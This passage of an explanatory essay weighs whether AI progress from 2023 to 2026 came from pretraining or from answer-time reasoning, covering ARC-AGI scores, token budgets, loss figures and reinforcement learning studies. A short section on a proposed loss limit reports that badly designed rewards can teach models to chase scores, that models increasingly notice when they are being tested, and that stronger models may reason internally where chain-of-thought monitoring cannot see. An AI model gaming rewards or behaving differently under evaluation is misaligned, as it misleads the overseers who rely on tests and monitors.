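On most tests, answer-time computation and a better base model both raise the score, so their effects are hard to separate. ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is unusual because years of larger pretraining runs hardly raised scores on it. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. A grid can have up to 900 cells, and a model that answers immediately has to settle on the rule before it writes the first cell.

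ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with rules that combine several steps. People need about five minutes per task. More than 400 untrained participants tried the tasks to check that people could solve them all.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without reasoning (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | – |
| o3, 6 samples per task (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | about $20 |
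| o3, 1,024 samples per task (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | about $3,000 |
| Models without reasoning (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | about 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning (late 2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 38% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a program that refines its answers (late 2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 |

(The costs for o3 are estimates from the time of its announcement.)

Four years of scaling raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 from 0%, for GPT-3 in 2020, to about 5%. o3 then added about 70 points within months. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 took roughly 170 times as much computation and halved the error rate from 24% to 12%. Most of the improvement was already there with 6 samples, so it came mainly from the model's ability to reason about the puzzles, and much less from drawing a thousand samples.

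*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces the next test in the series, reports that the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026. The foundation calls a language model "base" if it doesn't reason or otherwise adapt at answer time. It concludes that such models can only memorise and interpolate between patterns in their training data, and can't generalise to tasks unlike any they have seen.

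A reasoning model differs from a base model both in having room to write before it answers and in having been trained to use that room. Comparing their scores therefore supports the weak claim, that a model needs more than an immediate answer, but doesn't show how much of the gain requires the training that the middle claim is about.

Methods other than long written reasoning have also done well on these puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks without a language model, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in the task before it answers. Niu and colleagues would class this as learning at answer time rather than scaling, because it changes the model itself. A similar approach won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2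 with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. So almost any method that does substantial work on each new task seems to help on these puzzles.

Later scores are harder to interpret, because developers can generate millions of practice puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While testing Gemini 3, it found the model using the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test's name. A model with that much practice may need little new reasoning to solve a new puzzle, which is another example of amortised inference. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about answer-time computation than o3's was in 2024. o3's score was also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI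 had trained the version it submitted on most of the public training tasks.

### How far the gains go

Agents working on long tasks also succeed more often when they can use more tokens. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on seven benchmarks with different token limits, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million increased success rates on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 22% up to five million tokens. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks needed more than ten million tokens, and the newest models were still improving above 100 million.

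On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the standard limit. According to the institute, extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or slow. Best-of-N and tree search also depend on having a way to check answers, but an agent that runs its own tests calls the verifier itself.

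The institute also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task follows a power law in the time a human expert would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. At that rate, each doubling in the length of a task more than triples the tokens needed.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes two reasons spending on computation can rise. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may use more computation relative to the cost of human work. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people. The institute's figures suggest that both happen as tasks get longer. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, but the number of tokens increases about a millionfold, so the longer task uses about 400 times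 as many tokens per minute of human work.

Noam Brown, who made the comparison with poker, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that single scores obscure trends in both ability and safety. He proposes plotting performance against computation instead. For example, two models might score the same at a million tokens even though one has stopped improving and the other would do far better with a hundred million. Brown also wants companies to account for realistic, expensive use when they test for dangerous abilities.

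Researchers disagree about the shape of these curves. Genewein and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in June 2026, write that today's models have fairly limited room to improve this way and that performance levels off relatively quickly as computation increases. They doubt that longer thinking alone would take a human-level system far beyond human level, though they think large groups of such systems might get there. They argue, mostly on theoretical grounds, that brute-force search requires too much computation for nearly every interesting problem, so a system depends on built-in or learned assumptions about where to look, and those assumptions eventually limit what it can find. A revised version, which mentions AI proofs from that autumn, keeps the claim.

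James Tillman, writing for the research organisation Forethought in November, thinks that this is changing. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) separates gains up to the largest amount of computation that a model used per task in training from gains beyond it, which he calls compute extrapolation. For example, a model whose chains in training never exceeded 100,000 tokens might do better with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000 but gain nothing from a million. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 were like this. He thinks AI companies have learned to get past that limit only within the last year, and perhaps only in some fields.

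He sets the limit, N, so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that used no more than N tokens each. This prevents one unusually long task from setting the limit, since a model learns little from a single task. He then measures a ceiling, which is the multiple of N at which scores stop rising, and a slope, which is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the trend below N predicts. Suppose scores rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens and reach 50% at N. The trend predicts 60% at ten times N, so a real score of 57% gives a slope of 0.7. If scores stop rising at a hundred times N, the ceiling is 100.

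The two views conflict less than they seem to, because each model's performance can level off while later models level off at larger token budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance reached a plateau in every release period it examined, but the largest useful number of tokens kept growing. The AI Security Institute also found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. So Genewein and colleagues are probably right that any given model reaches a plateau, but their claim that this happens "relatively quickly" already looks doubtful for software and cybersecurity, where agents can check their own work.

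The newer gains may not be extrapolation in Tillman's sense. Companies may have trained their models on longer tasks, which would increase N and produce the same curves. Tillman points out that outsiders usually can't tell, because companies don't publish how much computation each training task used. But the number of tokens such training would require gives a rough clue. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. At a million tokens per attempt, the model would generate 160 billion tokens, which a large company could easily afford. At a billion tokens per attempt, it would generate 160 trillion, several times as many as in the largest pretraining runs whose token counts are public. Gains at a million tokens could therefore come from longer training tasks, but a model that keeps improving up to a billion is probably extrapolating.

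## Did the progress of 2023 to 2026 come from pretraining or from reasoning?

The models that gain most from very long runs are also the newest, and they have both better base models and more training in reasoning. Figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 let us roughly separate the two causes. From GPT-4 in March 2023 until late 2025, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed, apart from one unusually large model, while their abilities grew quickly. Most of that progress therefore came from reasoning. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, and that same year AI began to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

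### The disappointing runs of 2024

After GPT-4, many people expected a much larger and much better GPT-5 within a couple of years. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported in December 2024 that for about a year the leading companies had released surprisingly good small models, but no large model dramatically better than the last. Google's latest large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was a year old. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of its Claude 3.5 models, by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website.

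News reports suggested that the big training runs had gone badly. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus was late. The Information reported that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, called Orion, improved on earlier models, but much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That December, Sutskever said in his talk that pretraining as we know it would end. In 2023 he had told an interviewer that there was still plenty of data left.

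SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gave a different account. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as expected for its size, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI suggested that both accounts could be true, because a company with a dramatically better model would have sold it at a high price. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for the best version of o1.

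These reports are weak evidence about what scaling can do. One commentator later pointed out that almost no model on the market had used much more pretraining than GPT-4, so the public had seen little of what a larger run would produce.

In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. It was the best public test so far of a larger base model, because it had the usual finetuning but didn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Many people found it disappointing. The same commentator thought that larger pretraining runs still worked, but that reinforcement learning then used extra computation about 30 times more efficiently.

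### Loss against ability

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and compared both companies' models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table combines Pachocki's figures from OpenAI's essay with Kaplan's figures as reported by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

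| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | – | about 0.76 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
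| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 |

(Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains.)

GPT-4o and o1 provide about the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the public record. Their losses are equal, so their base models were about equally good at prediction and may have been the same model. Yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 7 points higher than its predecessor with almost no change in loss.

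On Epoch AI's own version of the index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's version. On Epoch AI's version, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 took 11 months, and would have taken more than three and a half years at the slower rate.

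GPT-4.5 looks better in this table than its reputation suggests. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, which came out nine months earlier, and that is about twice the usual rate of improvement for models without reasoning. But o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, had scored even higher with a worse base model.

We can use GPT-4.5 to estimate roughly what o3's score would have required from pretraining alone. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, loss would have to fall by about 0.062, to about 0.84, for a gain of 22 points. OpenAI got below that level in 2026. The estimate is weak because it relies on only two models, but it could be tested by giving a 2026 base model the same benchmarks without letting it reason. OpenAI's essay reports no such test. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the latest base models still did poorly on its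 oldest puzzles in March 2026, but most of the fall in loss came later.

Pachocki interprets the same record differently, associating each level of loss with new abilities: fluent conversation at 0.99, productive use of chain of thought at 0.91, and advanced mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8. On this account, OpenAI built reasoning models because GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 would have come from an ability that pretraining had supplied, even though the loss stayed the same while OpenAI was eliciting it.

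Some experiments support thresholds of this kind. Du (2024) found that on certain tasks, models do no better than random guessing until their loss falls below a particular level. Models of different sizes with the same loss also performed equally well. But this held only when the training data, tokenisation and network design stayed the same, and OpenAI has not kept them all fixed since GPT-3.5. In 2025, researchers re-examined earlier experiments and found that task performance followed loss predictably in only 39% of cases. Pachocki also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. It is easy to find thresholds afterwards when nearly everything about the models is improving at once.

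Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. This fits both men's evidence. A better base model fairly reliably makes a better system, and that system can still improve a great deal after pretraining.

The gains from reasoning may also have been less general than the index suggests. Epoch AI notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, and it wants more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Developers train reasoning models mostly on tasks with checkable answers, so one would expect the fastest improvement on those tasks.

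### Better steps or more of them?

o1 differs from GPT-4o in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the network's parameters, which could make each written step better, and it taught the model to write much longer chains of thought. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which produced both changes, but only the longer chains of thought require more computation at answer time.

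In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate what reasoning models gain by using more tokens from their other gains over base models. He used charts from OpenAI and Anthropic that plot accuracy against the number of tokens. With the same number of tokens, a reasoning model did noticeably better than its base model. But in his example, the reasoning model could also make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which raised accuracy much more.

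Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, both showing accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation at answer time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning thus added about half as much accuracy, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

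Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times as many tokens. On several benchmarks, o3 roughly matched o1 with a third as many tokens, and GPT-5 roughly matched o3 with a third as many again. He thinks o3 and GPT-5 each had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the model before, although for GPT-5 he infers this partly from the pattern in these results.

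Even with more data, the decomposition couldn't cleanly separate the effects of chain length and training, since longer chains help only because training taught the model to use them. If a base model would produce 30 times as many tokens without giving better answers, the gain from length is due to reinforcement learning as much as to the tokens. Ord recognises this when he describes the training as unlocking the longer chains. His result still matters for cost, because users have to pay for the tokens however we divide the credit.

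### Paying once or paying every time

Reinforcement learning at first improved models with little added computation because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, it used about 1% as much computation as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. Each row below has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, and each should bring a similar improvement.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
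|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that the company had already reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord thought its competitors were probably not far behind and that the gains that took little extra compute were almost over.

He also estimated how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to match one step in the GPT series, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. Using Jones's board-game results and an estimate from Epoch AI, he took that step to be worth 1,000 times as much computation at answer time. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answer-time computation for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. At Jones's measured rate, in which 15 times as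 much computation during play replaces ten times as much training, it falls to about 50,000. Even that increase would be out of reach for a company that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

This leaves longer answers, which take more computation every time the model is used. Suppose a company spends 100 units of computation on training a model and 100 on answering its users' questions. Reinforcement learning adds one unit to training. If every answer then becomes 30 times as long, answering the same questions takes 3,000 units. Gaining users spreads the cost of training over more people but raises the total cost of answering.

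Larger base models also need more compute at every use, which makes the contrast less sharp. If developers increase parameters and data equally, 100 times as much pretraining compute means ten times as many parameters, and each token takes about ten times as much compute to generate. That is still far less than the 1,000-fold increase in Ord's comparison. But a company can save long chains of thought for hard questions, while a larger model uses more compute on every question.

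Ord concluded that progress would depend increasingly on letting models think for longer, and that companies might have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. He based this partly on the view that pretraining had stalled, which was a fair reading of the record in October 2025 but was out of date within months.

### Why the loss fell in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

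The first line doesn't show an earlier burst of progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, but by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-5.2 was still close to the same level at the end of 2025. Kaplan's best examples all come from this long pause. The record therefore looks more like two periods of rapid progress with a pause between them than like slow progress that suddenly sped up.

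One explanation for the pause is hardware. A company that serves millions of people needs to hold the whole network in fast memory spread over a group of closely connected chips. Many recent networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so adding parameters requires little extra computation, but all of them still have to fit in memory. According to the commentator who defended larger pretraining runs, networks with several trillion parameters became practical only in late 2025, and only for Google and Anthropic. He expected OpenAI to get enough of the right hardware during 2026. If that is correct, companies stopped making their models larger because they couldn't serve them cheaply, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis had said about Claude 3.5 Opus.

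Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. He gives less credit to automated research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Anthropic attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. At about six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and McCandlish says much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, without a matching increase in computation.

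Pretraining can improve without being scaled, for example if researchers find a way to get a lower loss from the same chips and text. The 2026 figures are good evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit. They are weaker evidence that researchers could have got the same result by building larger versions of GPT-4, since neither company has said how much of the fall in loss came from size.

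### Could the fall be an artefact?

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so changes in the training data can distort the figures. Pachocki says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. It could also be a poor test of newer models, because adding more code to the training data reduces loss on code faster than loss on history or medicine. If OpenAI did this in 2026, the steep fall in loss would exaggerate how much its base models improved in general.

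Loss per token can also be misleading when models use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. For GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary, which allows longer tokens. Longer tokens carry more information each, so a model can have a higher loss per token without being any worse at predicting the text. Suppose the old tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one cuts it into 900. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910 on the file. A model with a loss of 0.904 per new token has a total loss of about 814, which is 11% lower, although the losses per token are almost the same.

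It isn't clear whether Pachocki's figures correct for this. If they don't, pretraining may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the table suggests. Kaplan's main comparisons are probably unaffected, since they begin with GPT-4o. Companies could avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the file's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how a tokeniser splits the text.

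Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. But every model predicts the same text, so an unusual choice of text should make the test easier or harder for all of them, and wouldn't easily produce a sudden bend in 2026. A leak could produce one, for example if newer models had trained on other OpenAI code that uses the same function names and conventions as the test files.

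A result from Microsoft makes a leak less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base on the same test with the same tokeniser and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code, yet its model's loss is far below the 0.90 where OpenAI's models had stayed for years. Both companies' low losses could still come from training on more code.

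Even an accurate loss is hard to interpret, because some of the surprise is unavoidable and nobody knows how much. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable surprise if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but less than a quarter if it is 0.3. OpenAI's essay predicts that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller falls will bring larger gains in intelligence. That may well be true, but it would make it difficult to predict the effects of later falls from those of earlier ones.

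### The mathematical results

Pachocki's strongest example comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been evaluating its models partly on open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting one groundbreaking result after another.

This is better evidence that the base model mattered than a correlation would be. OpenAI had reasoning models throughout that period, so time to reason was not enough for the earlier ones. But the new model may also have had more reinforcement learning or more time on each problem, and the essay gives no figures for either. Kaplan's examples show how much a model can improve from such changes alone.

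The individual results also all seem to involve a lot of computation at answer time. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations on most inputs. According to The Quantum Insider, its system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. A model that answers immediately could not have produced that proof. By the third day, a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have produced at least 17 million tokens, and a team many more.

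The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is similar, though less is known about how long it took. OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a refutation in October. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the key idea is fairly short. A better base model might find such an idea sooner, but a weaker one might also find it after enough attempts. We can't infer from the length of the finished proof how many failed attempts came before it.

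An invented example shows why the credit is hard to divide between pretraining and reasoning. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, a perfect verifier checks the finished proof, and a better base model raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%.

| Chance of finding the proof | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older base model | 0.1% | 12% |
| Better base model | 4% | 99% |

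The better base model alone adds about 4 percentage points and the extra attempts alone add about 12, but together they add almost 99. The remaining 83 points appear only when the two are combined, so there is no correct way to divide them between pretraining and reasoning.

A full test would need results for all four cells of this table. OpenAI's experience with open problems roughly covers the right-hand column, since older reasoning models failed on them and a newer one succeeded. The missing experiment is to give the new model the same problems and make it answer briefly. It would almost certainly fail on the famous ones, if only because a proof takes many tokens to write. Easier research problems, which a good model can sometimes solve in a page, would make a better test.

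For now, the timing suggests that the main change in 2026 was the base model. The long runs show that it still needed a lot of computation at answer time, which supports the weak claim. It is unclear how much of the change came from further training in reasoning, because companies usually release a new base model and new reinforcement learning together.

### Credit that crosses between the two

Pretraining one model can also improve another without lowering the second model's loss. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus, a large pretrained model, to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers. The Sonnet models became more capable while their loss stayed nearly constant. Kaplan's comparison would count that as a gain from later training, but if SemiAnalysis was right, part of it came from an expensive pretraining run for a different model.

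Reasoning models can also improve pretraining. Developers can use them to write worked solutions and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and add those to the next model's pretraining data. Reasoning models can also help design the next training run, which Pachocki says AI has begun to do at OpenAI. A lower loss in 2026 may therefore be partly due to the reasoning models of 2025, but neither company has published enough to determine how much.

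The two kinds of training also make each other more productive. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, so a better base model can learn from harder problems. This makes it hard to predict how much a new base model will help from how earlier ones performed after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 disappointed people in early 2025, but GPT-5.5, a later reasoning model, had a loss close to GPT-4.5's, so a base model of that quality could still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

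### A limit on loss

Whether the progress came from pretraining or reasoning matters in practice because Pachocki wants to slow AI down by having companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If abilities come from pretraining, such a limit would hold back the most dangerous ones regardless of how companies bring them out.

Kaplan supports publishing loss but objects to relying on a loss limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures show that a company could keep loss above the limit and still make its models much more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Companies might also respond with smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in that training can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that larger recent models did somewhat better in Anthropic's automated tests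 for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan adds that models are getting better at noticing when they are in a test, which makes those scores harder to trust.

He would rather combine several measures, including a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which is the order a limit on capability should give.

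Kaplan does accept one of the reasons for watching pretraining closely, which is that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning inside the network, without writing it in the chain of thought. A company that relies on reading those chains would then see less of how its models reach their answers, even if the answers kept improving.

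## Does training a model to reason give it new abilities or draw out old ones?

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index, although their base models were about equally good at predicting text. Reinforcement learning may have given o3 abilities that its base model lacked. Or it may only have drawn out abilities that were already there, which is how Pachocki sees the training that follows pretraining. If it only draws them out, pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can do. The middle claim, that developers must train a model to use computation at answer time, would also be weaker if some method without training could draw out the same abilities.

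Researchers have tried to answer this question by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They mostly use small open models, because they need access to both versions.

### One try or hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how many problems each model solved at least once in *k* tries. Results from one try show how reliable a model is, and results from hundreds of tries give some idea of what it can do at all. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics, from school word problems to competition questions. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with diagrams.

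With one try, the trained models won easily. But the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries, then usually went ahead. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. Longer training widened the gap, as in this run on olympiad-level problems:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
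|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning makes successful kinds of answer more likely, which leaves less probability for unusual answers that might solve a few other problems. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

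These models were not limited by their size. DeepSeek trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model on chains of thought written by R1, and the trained model did better than its base model at every number of tries. A small network can therefore learn abilities it did not get from pretraining, at least from a stronger teacher.

Lucky guesses may inflate the scores when models get hundreds of tries, but they don't seem to explain why the base models catch up. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. Among the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could occasionally guess without reasoning,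 they found valid chains for five of six problems from the base model and four of six from the trained one. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Whether an ability was "already in the base model" depends on how many tries the model is allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough tries it could produce any solution. Suppose a solution requires 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million tries. If training raises its chance on each decision to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. This ability would look new if the base model were allowed 256 tries, but not if it were allowed ten million. Long tasks involve many more than 20 decisions, so results on short competition problems may not carry over to them.

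### Problems the base model never solves

Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing about a problem that it fails on every attempt. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this on a graph-search task. They tried several remedies, including rewards for partial progress and for variety, but none worked if the base model never found a right answer. Adding easier examples to the training set worked without changing the learning algorithm.

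Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. Their 450-step run used 8 answers to each of 128 questions per step, or about 460,000 answers in total. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using several methods to keep its answers varied. The model's single-try success rate rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 points on logic puzzles. This shows that long training can keep raising single-try scores, but those scores don't show whether the model gained abilities the starting model lacked. The starting model had also already learned from R1's chains of thought.

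*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes more direct evidence from ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. ProRL extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the base model did poorly. Because ProRL trained on a large mixture of tasks, Sun and colleagues wanted a cleaner test. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about building factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining.

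Sun and colleagues started with a finetuned version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. It failed all 100 test puzzles of one type in 128 tries each, or 12,800 tries in total, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, until the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle, and switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, less than 1% of its programs worked, and then its success rate suddenly rose to almost 100%.

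This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce abilities that nobody would find by sampling the original model a few hundred times. On a harder type of puzzle, though, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It solved 60% to 70% of the problems that combined skills it had practised separately, up from almost none, but still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of solution. So the new abilities seem to come from combining old ones, and how far that can go is unknown.

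Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a little help where they got stuck. In each of three rounds, they found 10 problems that the model solved only after many tries and 10 that it narrowly failed to solve in 256 tries. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20 problems, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Because the method relies on a teacher, it is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone, but it suggests that a few examples can help a model keep learning where it would otherwise stop.

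### Sampling whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's best answers more common, it may be possible to do the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing each answer in proportion to

*p*(answer)*ᵅ*,

where *p* is the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer, including its chain of thought, and *α* is greater than 1. This is called power sampling. With *α* at 2, an answer that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. The method uses no verifier. It relies on the base model tending to give good reasoning a higher probability than bad reasoning.

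Developers already use a simpler kind of sharpening, low-temperature sampling, which raises each next token's probability to a power as the model writes. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose one first token, A, leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while another, B, leads to six answers with probability 0.1 each.

| First token | Ordinary sampling | Squaring first-token probabilities | Squaring whole-answer probabilities |
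|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 31% | 73% |
| B | 60% | 69% | 27% |

Low temperature squares the total probability of each first step, comparing 0.4² with 0.6², so A gets 0.16 / 0.52, or 31%. Power sampling squares the probability of each answer before adding them up, comparing 0.4² with 6 × 0.1², so A gets 0.16 / 0.22, or 73%. Power sampling favours A because it leads to the best answer, while low temperature favours B because many mediocre answers begin with it. In a real problem, B might be a popular first step that leads to many different muddled solutions.

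Power sampling must account for every possible continuation after a token, and there are far too many to list. Karan and Du therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method that can search through lists of diseases without scoring them all.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it, up to the end of the block.
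3. The program keeps either the old text or the rewrite, depending on how probable each is. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times.
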